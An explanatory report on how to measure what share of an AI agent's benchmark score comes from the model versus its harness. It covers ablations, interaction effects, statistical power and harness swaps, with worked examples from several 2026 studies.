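# Measuring How Much of an AI Result Comes from the Model and How Much from Its Harness

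## Why a result belongs to a model and its harness together

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results until it finishes or runs out of time. Benchmarks score agents on a fixed set of tasks with a grading procedure, and leaderboards usually list each score next to the name of a model. But the model is only part of what produced the score. A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it needs other software to open files or click buttons, and someone has to design that software and choose its settings.

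The *model* is the trained neural network, with its weights (the numbers learned in training) fixed. The *harness*, which some researchers call a "scaffold", is everything around the model that turns it into an agent: the prompts, tools, context and memory handling, retries, checks and stopping rules. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses, and many different models can run inside them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the practitioners' shorthand as "Agent = Model + Harness".

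Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness from the evaluation harness, the software that hands out the tasks, records the runs and grades them. In this report, "harness" on its own means the agent harness.

### One turn of the agent loop

A harness runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) goes through the steps Codex takes when a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

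First the harness builds the context, the text that the model will read. Codex includes standing instructions, a list of tools with descriptions (a shell for running commands, a planning tool, web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's one-line request. The model then responds. In Bolin's example, it outputs some reasoning and a request to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The command has not run yet, because the model has only produced text that names it.

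The harness then runs the command and updates the state by adding the result to its record of the run. Last, it determines whether to stop. Codex continues if the model called a tool and ends the run if the model wrote an ordinary message to the user. The loop therefore repeats, with a longer context each time, until the model writes that it has added the diagram. If the record grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so what the model can still read late in a long task also depends on the harness.

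(Bolin uses "turn" for the whole journey from the user's message to the final reply. Here a turn is one pass round the loop, with one answer from the model.)

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, put the same loop into symbols. They define a harness as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, for context, update and stopping. The harness runs a model $m$ on a task $x$. It starts from the task's initial state $s_0$ and goes through three steps again and again, as long as $T_h(s_t) = 0$. The harness builds the context,

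$$c_t = C_h(s_t),$$

then the model answers with an action,

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t),$$

and the harness carries the action out and updates the state,

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t; x).$$

The subscript $t$ counts turns. The state $s_t$ holds everything about the run so far: the history, files, plan, condition of the environment and remaining budget. $C_h$ builds the context $c_t$ from that state. The model's probability distribution over possible outputs given that context is $\pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, and $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the same context can lead to different outputs on different runs. The output $a_t$ is the action. $U_h$ carries it out in the environment of task $x$, collects whatever comes back as the observation $o_t$, and produces the next state $s_{t+1}$. The stopping rule $T_h$ returns 0 while the run should go on. The trajectory $\tau$ is the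 complete record of the run, and the task's grader $R_x$ turns it into a score $Y = R_x(\tau)$ between 0 and 1.

The model appears only once, in the middle expression, and its only input is $c_t$. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the model therefore has no access to the state, no memory between turns beyond what the harness puts back into the context, and no way to correct an error that the harness fails to report. They grant that a better model makes fewer errors, but the harness determines what happens after an error. They therefore write the score as $B(M, H)$, a function of both the model and the harness, and the calculation contains no score for $M$ alone. Wang and colleagues accordingly define an agent as the pair $(m, h)$.

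How much the harness matters has to be measured, and sometimes its effect is small or negative. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models on 58 chains of coding requests under mini-swe-agent, a deliberately small harness, and under three other harnesses. None of the other three raised any model's pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed). In five of the twelve comparisons, the pass rate fell by more than chance would readily explain.

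### Contributions and baselines

A part's *contribution* is the difference between the result with that part in place and the result with something else, the *baseline*, in its place. The part can be the model, the whole harness or one *component* of the harness, meaning a separable piece such as a tool, a memory store or a planning step.

How much a harness contributes to a result depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues cite an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 passes 45.9% of tasks in a standardised harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code. Relative to SEAL, Claude Code therefore contributes 9.5 percentage points. Relative to no harness at all, it contributes practically all of the 55.4, since a bare model cannot access the code it is meant to change. Relative to a better harness, its contribution would be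 negative. The model's contribution likewise depends on which other model it is compared with.

A harness's contribution looks larger when it is measured against a weak baseline. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that GPT-4 went from 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, another software benchmark, in an early harness built around text retrieval, to 28.3% in a later harness called CodeR. The 25.6-point gain reflects how little the early harness could do as much as how good CodeR was.

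Measuring components also requires choosing how to divide the harness. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide it into six parts: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and permissions. *Beyond the Model* (2026) has twelve modules and studies five of them. Components also don't have to match the three procedures in the formula. A planning tool, for example, changes both what $C_h$ gives the model and what $U_h$ keeps for the next turn. A claim that planning is worth four points is therefore specific to one harness and one way of dividing it.

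### Why the contributions need not add up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak and a strong model each run in a plain and a rich harness, on the same tasks.

| Pass rate | Plain harness | Rich harness | Gain from the rich harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Strong model | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Gain from the strong model | 20 points | 40 points | |

The strong model in the rich harness has a pass rate 50 points higher than the weak model in the plain harness. How much of the difference comes from the harness?

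Compared with the weak model in the plain harness, the strong model alone adds 20 points and the rich harness alone adds 10, but together they add 50. Neither change alone produces the other 20 points. Starting instead from the strong model in the rich harness, going back to the plain harness lowers the score by 30 points, and going back to the weak model lowers it by 40. These losses sum to 70, which is 20 more than the total gain. The harness therefore accounts for one fifth of the gain by the first calculation and three fifths by the second, and both calculations are correct.

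The 20-point difference is the *interaction*, the part of a result that depends on the combination of model and harness. It is the difference between the two harness gains (30 − 10) or the two model gains (40 − 20), and can also be calculated directly from the four cells (70 − 40 − 30 + 20). When the interaction is zero, the contributions add up and their order doesn't matter. Otherwise, dividing the 50 points between model and harness requires a convention for splitting the interaction, such as Shapley values.

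Other fields ran into this problem long ago. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Lewontin compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each man laid, but if one prepares the mortar and the other lays the bricks, Lewontin calls it absurd to work out their shares from the volumes of mortar and brick. He was writing about genes and environment, and he thought researchers should study the full table of outcomes for each combination, which here means the four pass rates. In epidemiology, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the fractions of a disease attributed to separate exposures can sum to more than 100%. The same thing happens in the calculation from the top of the table, where the losses sum to 70 points out of a 50-point gain.

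Real interactions between model and harness can be larger than the one in the invented example. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses, and one of their task sets is hospital administration in a web browser. On those tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, passed none in Codex and 26% in Claude Code. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, passed 42% in Codex and 47% in Claude Code, a gap no larger than the variation between repeated runs. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, compared four models in the same two harnesses and found that which harness scored higher depended on the model.

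*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) finds published predictions that strong models gain more from a rich harness, as in the table, and others that they gain less. Its own experiment, with five harnesses and small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, did not settle the matter because the direction changed with the choice of statistic. But it illustrates how an interaction arises. When a very small model fails, it typically ends its run normally and leaves an empty folder. A stopping rule like the one in Codex, which accepts the model's report that the work is finished, suits a model whose reports are usually right. Replacing it with a rule that first checks for the output should help the small model a lot and the reliable one very little, an interaction with the opposite sign to the one in the table.

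### The model, the system and the people

People often use a single score to answer several questions at once. Zhang and colleagues complain that people read the same number as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress and a property of the agent, when only the last reading is well defined. When judging a result, it helps to ask separately what the model can do alone, what the deployed system can do, and how much human work the result needed.

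A model cannot attempt an agent task without a harness, so no result on such a task measures the model alone. Researchers can instead measure how each model does in the same small, published harness. This gives a fair ranking, but only for that harness, and a failure there does not show that the model lacked the ability. Wang and colleagues checked how often runs ended in an answer on two of their four task sets, clinical calculation and finding facts in long patient histories. Among the ten combinations of model and task set, the share of runs with an answer differed between harnesses by as much as 54 percentage points. On the questions that got an answer in every harness, average scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 out of 1 in eight of the ten combinations. Those questions may well have been easier, so the true gap could be wider. In most cases, the harness affected whether a run produced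 an answer much more than whether the answer was right.

The deployed system is the model and harness as people will use them, together with their budget. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes one model that received the same request for a computer game twice. Working as a single agent, it took 20 minutes and $9 and produced a broken game. In a fuller harness with several agents, it took 6 hours and $200 and produced a working one. Someone who wants a game needs to know only the second result and its price, not how much of it came from the model. For someone judging the model, the result shows that it can build a game given $200 and the right harness, which is a weaker claim than "the model can build a game".

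People can do a lot of the work behind a result even when the system does all the visible labour. The same source describes a team at OpenAI that built a software product of about a million lines, none of them written by hand. Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and internal structure to pursue its goals. The team used harness engineering, which means designing the layer around the model. Neither the number of handwritten lines nor a pass rate includes the hours spent on that layer.

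The distinction matters most when someone announces a result as an AI milestone, because the announcement usually reports what a system did, and readers take it as what a model can do, perhaps unaided. The two can differ widely. On the same day in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, in two different harnesses. What to expect next also depends on where the result came from. If most of it came from the model, the improvement will probably show up in other harnesses and on other tasks. If it came from the harness, competitors may be able to reproduce it within weeks using models they already have, provided the interaction between model and harness is small. If the gain took months of expert attention, others can repeat it only if they can get similar expertise for as long.

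## Removing components one at a time

An ablation removes or disables one component of a harness and measures the change in the result. The experimenter fixes the model, the tasks and the budget of tokens, turns and time, and runs the full harness on every task. Then they switch off one component, rerun the same tasks and subtract the new pass rate from the old one. The difference is the component's *leave-one-out drop*. A harness with eight components takes nine rounds of runs, one with everything on and one for each removal. Testing every combination, as Shapley values require, would take 256 rounds.

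One can also add a single component to a minimal harness. The rise in the pass rate is that component's *add-one-in gain*. Mini-swe-agent, the small harness in the BOBA comparison, is a natural starting point. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding harnesses, reports that it has about 100 lines of code and a shell as its only tool. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from software projects, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. Those figures are self-reported and come from different models and dates, but they suggest that a minimal harness can score well, which leaves less room for an added component to raise the pass rate.

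In symbols, let $v(S)$ be the pass rate when the optional components in the set $S$ are on. $N$ is the full set, and $\varnothing$ means that only the minimal harness is running. For component $i$, the drop $D_i$ and the gain $G_i$ are

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}), \qquad G_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

Experimenters also have to define what "off" means for each component. They can delete a harness's sub-agents (helper agents that take over part of a task), but deleting the agent loop leaves no agent, so an ablation of the loop has to replace it with a simpler one. The size of the drop in performance then depends on which simpler loop they use.

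### Tools that overlap and tools that need each other

Suppose two tools together raise a pass rate from 40% to 60% (the numbers are invented). In one harness, both are search tools, and either is enough to find the right file. In another, one tool numbers the buttons on a web page and the other clicks a button by its number, so neither is useful without the other.

| | Neither tool | Either tool alone | Both tools | Drop for each | Gain for each |
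|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two search tools | 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Numbering and clicking | 40% | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 0 points |

Removing either search tool alone does not lower the score, but removing both lowers it by 20 points. The leave-one-out drops therefore understate the search tools' contribution. The add-one-in gains overstate it, because they sum to 40 points when the two tools together add only 20. The errors are reversed for the browser tools, where removing one tool lowers the score by the full 20 points and adding one alone gives no worthwhile gain.

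The interaction explains the pattern. With two components, $D_A = G_A + I$, where $I$ is the interaction, calculated from the four cells as it was for models and harnesses. It is −20 points for the search tools and +20 for the browser tools. With more components, let $w_T$ be the part of the gain that appears only when every component in the group $T$ is on (it is negative when the components overlap). Deleting any member of the group destroys that part, so a gain that needs three components disappears in three separate ablations, and the drops count it three times:

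$$v(N) - v(\varnothing) = \sum_T w_T, \qquad \sum_i D_i = \sum_T |T|\, w_T .$$

If the drops from removing each component sum to more than the total gain from all of them, the components on balance depend on each other, and if the drops sum to less, the components on balance overlap. The gains from adding each component alone to the baseline leave out these interactions.

Real harnesses overlap as well. Wang and colleagues switched off summarisation, which condenses older history when the context fills up, in two open-source harnesses, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with an 80,000-token window, answering questions about long patient histories. OpenClaw's pass rate fell from 62% to 44%, while Hermes stayed at 83%. Wang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw ends an attempt with an error when the history outgrows the window, whereas Hermes trims the history and continues. A leave-one-out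 test in Hermes therefore puts the value of summaries at zero, because Hermes has a substitute. (The Hermes test covered only 23 attempts, so it could have missed a modest effect.)

### The Harness² ablation

In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model improves the harness of another. Claude Opus 4.8 reads records of Gemini 3.5 Flash attempting a task, edits the files that make up Gemini's harness, tests the edits on the same task and keeps those that seem to help, without seeing a score. Each task gets its own harness. The editable files include prompts, skills (written procedures that the model loads when needed) and scripts (small programs it can run).

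Xu and colleagues ran the ablation on 100 tasks from WorkBuddy-Bench, a benchmark of office-style tasks in three domains. A task's score is the share of its checks that the output passes, so the figures below are points on a 100-point scale rather than pass rates. The ablation started with Gemini running in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

| Harness | Code | Web | Office | Average | Drop in average |
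|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.4 | 69.9 | 74.0 | 72.4 | |
| Full improved harness | 80.8 | 78.3 | 83.4 | 80.8 | |
| Without prompts | 78.8 | 76.0 | 83.1 | 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Without skills | 77.2 | 71.4 | 77.9 | 75.5 | 5.3 |
| Without scripts | 79.3 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 | 3.7 |

The improved harness gained 8.4 points, and the three drops sum to 10.5. Dividing each drop by the gain attributes 63% of the improvement to skills, 44% to scripts and 18% to prompts, for a total of 125%. Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% would hide that some of the points have been counted twice. The three groups also don't cover the whole harness, since Xu and colleagues left the sub-agents and plug-ins in place.

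The most likely reason is that these components depend on each other by design. A skill in Harness² can carry its own helper scripts, and the editing model must name every skill in the prompt text that Gemini always receives. If a skill includes an instruction to check spreadsheets with a particular script, removing either the skill or the script loses the points from that check, so those points are counted twice. The double counting is largest on the Office tasks, where scripts matter most. There, the drops for skills and scripts are 5.5 and 7.4 points, which together exceed the whole gain of 9.4. On the Code tasks, all three drops together come to 7.1 points, close to the gain of 7.4.

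Xu and colleagues say only that several groups contribute and that the results do not establish additive effects. Chance could also explain the excess of 2.1 points. For this model on this benchmark, the published standard deviations between runs range from 0.9 points for the starting harness to 2.5 for a harness after one improvement step, and each score averages three runs. The excess combines five such scores and counts the full harness twice, so its standard error is between 1.5 and 4 points. By the same figures, the 1.5-point drop for prompts is indistinguishable from zero, while the 5.3-point drop for skills appears real.

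Xu and colleagues deleted each group from harnesses that Opus had already improved and did not run the improvement process again. Every remaining file had been written to work with the deleted ones, so a prompt might still include an instruction for Gemini to load a skill that no longer existed. The drops therefore measure what the finished harness loses, which can overstate how much the component was needed. If no skills had been available, Opus might have put the same procedures into the prompts.

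### Improving the harness again after each removal

One remedy is to delete the component and optimise the rest of the harness again before comparing. In principle, retuning cannot make the drop in performance larger, because a perfect search over harnesses without component $i$ would return the old harness with $i$ deleted if nothing better existed.

In *Building Agent Harnesses for Scientific Curation from Multimodal Sources*, Zhang and Liu (2026) removed components one at a time from Beaver, a harness that turns papers on Alzheimer's disease trials into structured records. An automated search developed Beaver over 34 iterations, each time proposing a change, testing it on eight papers and keeping it if the score improved. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the extracted fields match expert curators' records. Zhang and Liu gave each ablated version a search of the same length.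 All versions use GPT-5.4 inside Copilot CLI, an off-the-shelf harness.

| Version | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Copilot CLI | 57.4 | |
| Full Beaver | 81.0 | |
| Without provenance traces | 70.7 | 10.3 |
| Without tools for tables and figures | 66.1 | 14.9 |
| Without the staged workflow | 60.5 | 20.5 |

The drops sum to 45.7 points, almost twice the 23.6 that Beaver gained over plain Copilot CLI. Retuning therefore did not remove the double counting, and this time the excess is far too large to be chance variation between runs, since the standard deviations are between 0.7 and 2.1 points. The version without stages still had the tools, the traces and the search but scored only 3.1 points more than plain Copilot CLI, so most of what those parts contribute depends on the staged workflow.

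For one paper, the curators' reference has three rows, one for each arm of the trial, and Beaver produced exactly those three. Without the staged workflow, the agent listed every combination of visit and endpoint it found in the tables, 72 rows in all, and scored 0.46 out of 1. On another paper, the version without stages scored slightly higher than Beaver, 0.78 against 0.76, so even a 20-point average drop doesn't mean a component helps on every paper.

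Removing provenance traces, the notes that link each extracted value to its evidence in the paper, lowered the score by 10.3 points, even though the traces themselves aren't scored. Zhang and Liu suggest that the traces help mainly during development, because they make failed runs easier to diagnose and so lead to better revisions. If so, deleting them from the finished harness might lower the score much less. An ablation that includes a new search removes the component during development as well as from the finished harness, so the drop in score combines both effects.

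Xu and colleagues also ran an ablation on the improvement process rather than the finished files. They removed either the library of lessons from earlier tasks, the division of proposals into general and domain-specific ones, or the step that merges proposals, and then improved the harnesses again without it. The smaller version of Harness² used in this test scored 77.5 on WorkBuddy-Bench with all three components, and the removals lowered the score by 3.1, 2.9 and 1.6 points, respectively. These drops add up to 7.6 points, more than the 5.1 points that version gained over the starting harness.

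Retuning takes many more tokens. Zhang and Liu's three extra searches used about 2 billion, on top of the 743 million for Beaver itself. Search results also depend partly on luck, and an unlucky search makes the missing component look important. Running each finished harness three times measures only the variation in the final runs. The eight development papers are also among the 23 in Beaver's evaluation, so about a third of the test material had already guided the search.

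Whether to retune the rest of the harness after removing a component depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. An engineer who wants to cut costs by deleting a part from a working harness needs to measure the drop in performance without retuning, because that is the drop users would experience. Testing a general claim, such as that agents need planning or memory, requires retuning, because a competitor without that component would have tuned everything else to work without it.

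### Components that never run

Wang and colleagues ran the cleanest one-switch-at-a-time experiment among these studies. They built a small harness for it, MH-Lab, with one fixed loop and three switches. When *context management* is on, the model summarises older history as the context fills up; when it is off, the full history stays in the context. The *planning* switch controls whether the harness provides a tool for updating a plan and displays that plan on every turn. When *tool exposure* is on, the harness lists all the task's tools directly. Switching it off hides the tools behind a search function rather than removing them, so this switch compares two designs.

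Wang and colleagues ran the full harness and the three ablated versions with two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-OSS-120B. They scheduled three attempts at each of their 107 medical tasks for every combination of model and harness, or 2,568 attempts in total. For each comparison, they paired attempts that had the same task and the same random seed, which initializes the model's sampling.

The largest effects were on the browser tasks, which involved hospital administration. Removing context management lowered the pass rate by 39 percentage points for Qwen (from 44%; 95% interval 22 to 57 points) and by 17 points for GPT-OSS (from 18%; 95% interval 7 to 28 points). The pass rates fell because the history exceeded the input limit, which the logs show happened in 67 of Qwen's 72 attempts and 48 of GPT-OSS's 65. Token use also fell by more than half, but only because the attempts ended early.

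Removing either of the other two components also lowered GPT-OSS's pass rate on these tasks, by 18 points for planning and 15 for tool exposure. The three drops add up to 50 points, even though the full harness passed only 18% of attempts. This is because each component was close to necessary, so removing any one of them eliminated nearly the whole score. Qwen's pass rate on the browser tasks did not change without planning or with the tools hidden.

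Removing a component can change how runs end even when the average score barely changes. On clinical calculations, removing planning changed Qwen's average score by only 0.02 but raised the number of attempts that ended without the required output from 24 to 47 out of 96.

A component can also show no effect because it is rarely or never used. Before building MH-Lab, Wang and colleagues counted how often the components of the commercial and open-source harnesses were used in their main experiment. Three harnesses made skills available to the model in every attempt, but no model opened one. Skills made the largest difference in Harness², where Opus had written them for the specific task. Summarisation ran in only 2–5% of attempts, because the models' context windows were large enough for nearly all of them.

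Switching off a part like that can barely move the result. Suppose the component runs in a fraction $p$ of attempts, and in each of those it turns a failure into a success. Pairing attempts with and without it gives a difference of 1 in a fraction $p$ of the pairs and 0 in the rest. The average difference is $p$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Over $n$ pairs, the expected test statistic (the average divided by its standard error) is therefore at most

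$$z = \sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

With $p = 0.02$ and 69 pairs, the test statistic is 1.19, well below the 1.96 that a 5% test requires. With $p = 0.05$ and 96 pairs, it is 2.25, which would only just pass even if the component rescued every attempt in which it runs. Real components rescue fewer, and differences between repeated runs make their effects even harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues cut MH-Lab's input limit to 65,536 tokens, a quarter of what Qwen had in the main experiment, to make summaries necessary. Under that limit, removing context management lowered the score by 39 points. At the original window sizes, context management ran in at most 5% of attempts, so it can't have added more than about 5 points. Only the second figure applies to someone who runs the model with its normal window. Counting how often a component ran is easy once the logs exist, and a published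 ablation that leaves out the count is hard to interpret when the drop is near zero.

Some components make results worse. Hermes hides some of its tools behind a search function, much like MH-Lab with tool exposure off. When Wang and colleagues turned this feature off, Qwen's pass rate rose from 17% to 50% on 12 browser tasks. The cause is probably the one seen in the MH-Lab logs, where the models usually found the hidden tool but then tried to call it by its own name instead of through the required wrapper, and the harness rejected the call.

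### Coding agents, and harnesses that make the decisions

The most relevant ablation for coding agents is in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026). Lin and colleagues started with a harness that had only a shell and let an automated process develop tools, memory, sub-agents and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools). The resulting harness scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the ablation shows that the improvement comes from the tools, middleware and long-term memory, not from the system prompt alone.

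This fits the small drop for prompts in Harness², which adopted Lin and colleagues' way of dividing a harness into files and added one component. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the two papers seem to have run different tests. Harness² removed a whole group of prompt files, while "alone" suggests that Lin and colleagues added the system prompt to the starting harness. A prompt that explains how to use a tool can be useless alone but valuable with the tool, and adding one component at a time would miss that. Fan and colleagues also ablate the components of coding agents in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026).

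*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and removes the scaffold. As Wang and colleagues summarize it, the paper's point is that a score reflects the model only if the harness leaves the decisions to the model. Beaver's harness doesn't always do this. Once the agent has extracted a patient group's baseline and its change from baseline, ordinary code adds them and fills in the final value, so part of Beaver's accuracy on that field comes from the code rather than from GPT-5.4.

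Removing a component whose code makes a decision gives that decision back to the model. The drop in score shows how much worse the model is at that step than the code, so a better model would make the drop smaller. Removing a component that only supplies information, such as the tool for reading figures, is a different test, because the model has to make the same decision with less information. Readers can't tell from a list that mixes the two kinds of drop how much of the work the model was doing.

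### How many attempts a comparison needs

Most drops between mature harnesses are a few points, and a few points are expensive to detect. Suppose each of two harnesses makes $n$ attempts, and both pass rates are near $p$. The observed difference then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. The usual standard is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To meet it, the true difference $\delta$ has to be about 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the test and 0.84 for the power. Solving for $n$ gives

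$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}.$$

At a pass rate of 70%, detecting a 10-point drop takes about 340 attempts per harness, and detecting a 5-point drop takes about 1,340. A 3-point drop takes about 3,700, which means running a 100-task benchmark 37 times in each harness. To detect drops that small, a leave-one-out study of eight components would need about 33,600 attempts across nine harnesses. Testing eight components also raises the risk of a false alarm. If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one drop looked significant.

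Published ablations often fall far short of this. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, gave Qwen3-8B a summariser and a separate step that corrects its code, and tested it once on each of 168 tasks that involve calling software services. A compressed version of the model passed 3.0% of tasks (about 5) in the plain harness, 4.8% (about 8) with the correction step and 5.9% (about 10) with both additions. They conclude that the correction step accounts for most of the improvement, but it added about three passes and the summariser about two. The 95% intervals for the plain and the full harness, 1.3–6.8% and 3.3–10.6%, overlap widely, and by the formula, detecting a difference of that size takes roughly 800 attempts per harness.

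The design used by McClendon and colleagues has another limitation, which more attempts would not fix. They added the components in a fixed order and credited each with the increase at its step. These increases always sum to the total gain, but adding the components in another order could change their shares. They never tested the summariser without the correction step.

Scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the component. Wang and colleagues added a reminder to Hermes that prompts the model to file its answer if it hasn't done so. With GPT-OSS on 23 questions, the pass rate fell from 65% to 52%, a difference of three questions. The reminder changed none of the scores, because the model filed only four answers after a reminder and all four were wrong. The drop came from attempts that had already gone differently before any reminder appeared.

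### What pairing saves

The formula assumes that the two harnesses are tested on separate random samples of tasks. In an ablation, both can be tested on the same tasks, and comparing the results task by task removes the noise that comes from some tasks being easier than others.

Suppose 60% of tasks always pass, 20% always fail and 20% are a coin toss. The overall pass rate is 70%, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. In a paired comparison, the tasks that always pass and the tasks that always fail cancel out, and only the coin tosses add noise. If $p_i$ is the chance of passing task $i$, the formula becomes

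$$n \approx \frac{16\,\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{\delta^2},$$

where the bar is an average over tasks. Here the average is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and detecting a 3-point drop takes about 890 attempts per harness instead of 3,700. Most of those pairs would agree. The evidence would come from the 90 or so that don't, with perhaps 58 where only the full harness passed and 31 where only the ablated one did. The saving varies with the benchmark. It disappears if every task is equally uncertain, and it shrinks if the component helps on some tasks and hurts on others. It also needs the analysis to keep the pairs together, because running the same tasks and then comparing two overall pass rates with the standard formula throws the saving away.

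Also pairing runs by random seed adds little. Wang and colleagues found that their serving software did not reproduce a run exactly even with the same seed, and one early difference can change the rest of an attempt.

Running 100 tasks 37 times gives a precise answer about those 100 tasks, but a component that helps on them may not help on others. Wang and colleagues account for this by averaging the repeated runs of each task, then resampling the tasks to calculate their intervals. With only 24 browser tasks, the interval for a 39-point loss is 35 points wide.

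### Machines, time limits and failed requests

Some of the variation in agent scores comes from the computing set-up, and in an ablation it can look like the effect of a component. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of whole harnesses, OpenClaw's default limit on the length of the model's output cut off tool calls on 15 of the 32 clinical calculation tasks, until they raised the limit. Time limits also affect scores. Wang and colleagues rescored their runs as if they had stopped earlier. Averaged over five models, the gap in answer rates between the best and worst harness on those tasks was 49 percentage points with a 15-minute limit and 29 with the full hour. A component that makes the agent slower but more thorough could therefore look harmful at 15 minutes and useful at 60.

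Components also change how much computing an attempt uses. In MH-Lab, Qwen ran out of time on 22 of 96 calculation attempts with planning and on 44 without it. Two other attempts without planning, on pathology images, hit the 200 GiB memory cap when a script loaded a whole slide at once. No other version of the harness reached the cap, which was the same for all versions.

Experimenters must also decide how to count attempts that broke for technical reasons. Wang and colleagues excluded 26 GPT-OSS attempts, 23 of them on the browser tasks, because the serving software could not parse the model's responses. Whether these were equipment failures or model failures is debatable, since the model wrote the unparseable text. Counting every excluded attempt as a failure changed GPT-OSS's loss on the browser tasks from 17 to 14 points for context management, from 18 to 17 for planning, and from 15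 to 12 for tool exposure. The conclusions held, but two of the three losses changed by 3 points, and detecting a drop of that size would take 3,700 attempts per harness.

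## Running the same model in different harnesses

A harness swap replaces the whole harness instead of one component. The experimenter keeps the model, the tasks and the grader fixed, runs every task in harness $A$ and again in harness $B$, and subtracts. If $v(m,h)$ is the score of model $m$ in harness $h$, the swap effect is

$$E_m(A \to B) = v(m,B) - v(m,A).$$

A swap takes only two rounds of runs, and the experimenter doesn't need to see inside either harness. It therefore suits commercial products, whose parts outsiders often can't switch off. But it measures only the combined effect of all the differences between the harnesses. If $B$ has a planning step, a better search tool and a different way of shortening old history, the experimenter can't tell from the two scores how much each one contributed.

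Keeping the model fixed also means keeping its settings fixed. Providers let users choose how much hidden reasoning a model does before it acts, and the best-known harness swap of 2026 has very different effects depending on that setting.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the same model in two harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by acting what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all the games. The score reflects both whether the model wins and how many actions it needs compared with human players. A game can last hundreds of turns, so it matters what the model still knows about earlier turns, which the two harnesses handle differently.

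The Standard harness gives models from every provider the same minimal interface. The model can write visible notes, and the harness carries forward the ones the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning (the private working it produces before it acts) after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again from a record of its past moves and the brief notes beside them. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

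The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each provider designed for its own models. For Astra, it passes the hidden reasoning back with the next request, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets long, it uses compaction, which replaces older material with a shorter version instead of cutting it off. The adapter adds no facts about the games. In the notation of the agent loop, the harnesses differ in $C_h$, the procedure that builds the context.

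ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort on its Semi-Private set, tasks it keeps off the public internet.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
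| medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

The harness is worth 36 points at maximum effort, 60 at medium and 80 at low, for one model on one set of tasks. (The usual headline pair, 62.7% and 99.9%, compares maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other.)

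Much of this variation comes from the ceiling. Every adapter score is between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the swap effect is roughly whatever the Standard harness left to gain. An alternative is to divide the effect by the room above the Standard score:

$$\frac{v(m,B) - v(m,A)}{1 - v(m,A)}.$$

By this measure, the adapter removes 96% of the shortfall at maximum effort, 97% at medium and 98% at low. In one row, the harness adds 36 points, which removes nearly all the failures. The share of failures removed stays about the same from row to row, but the number of points added varies.

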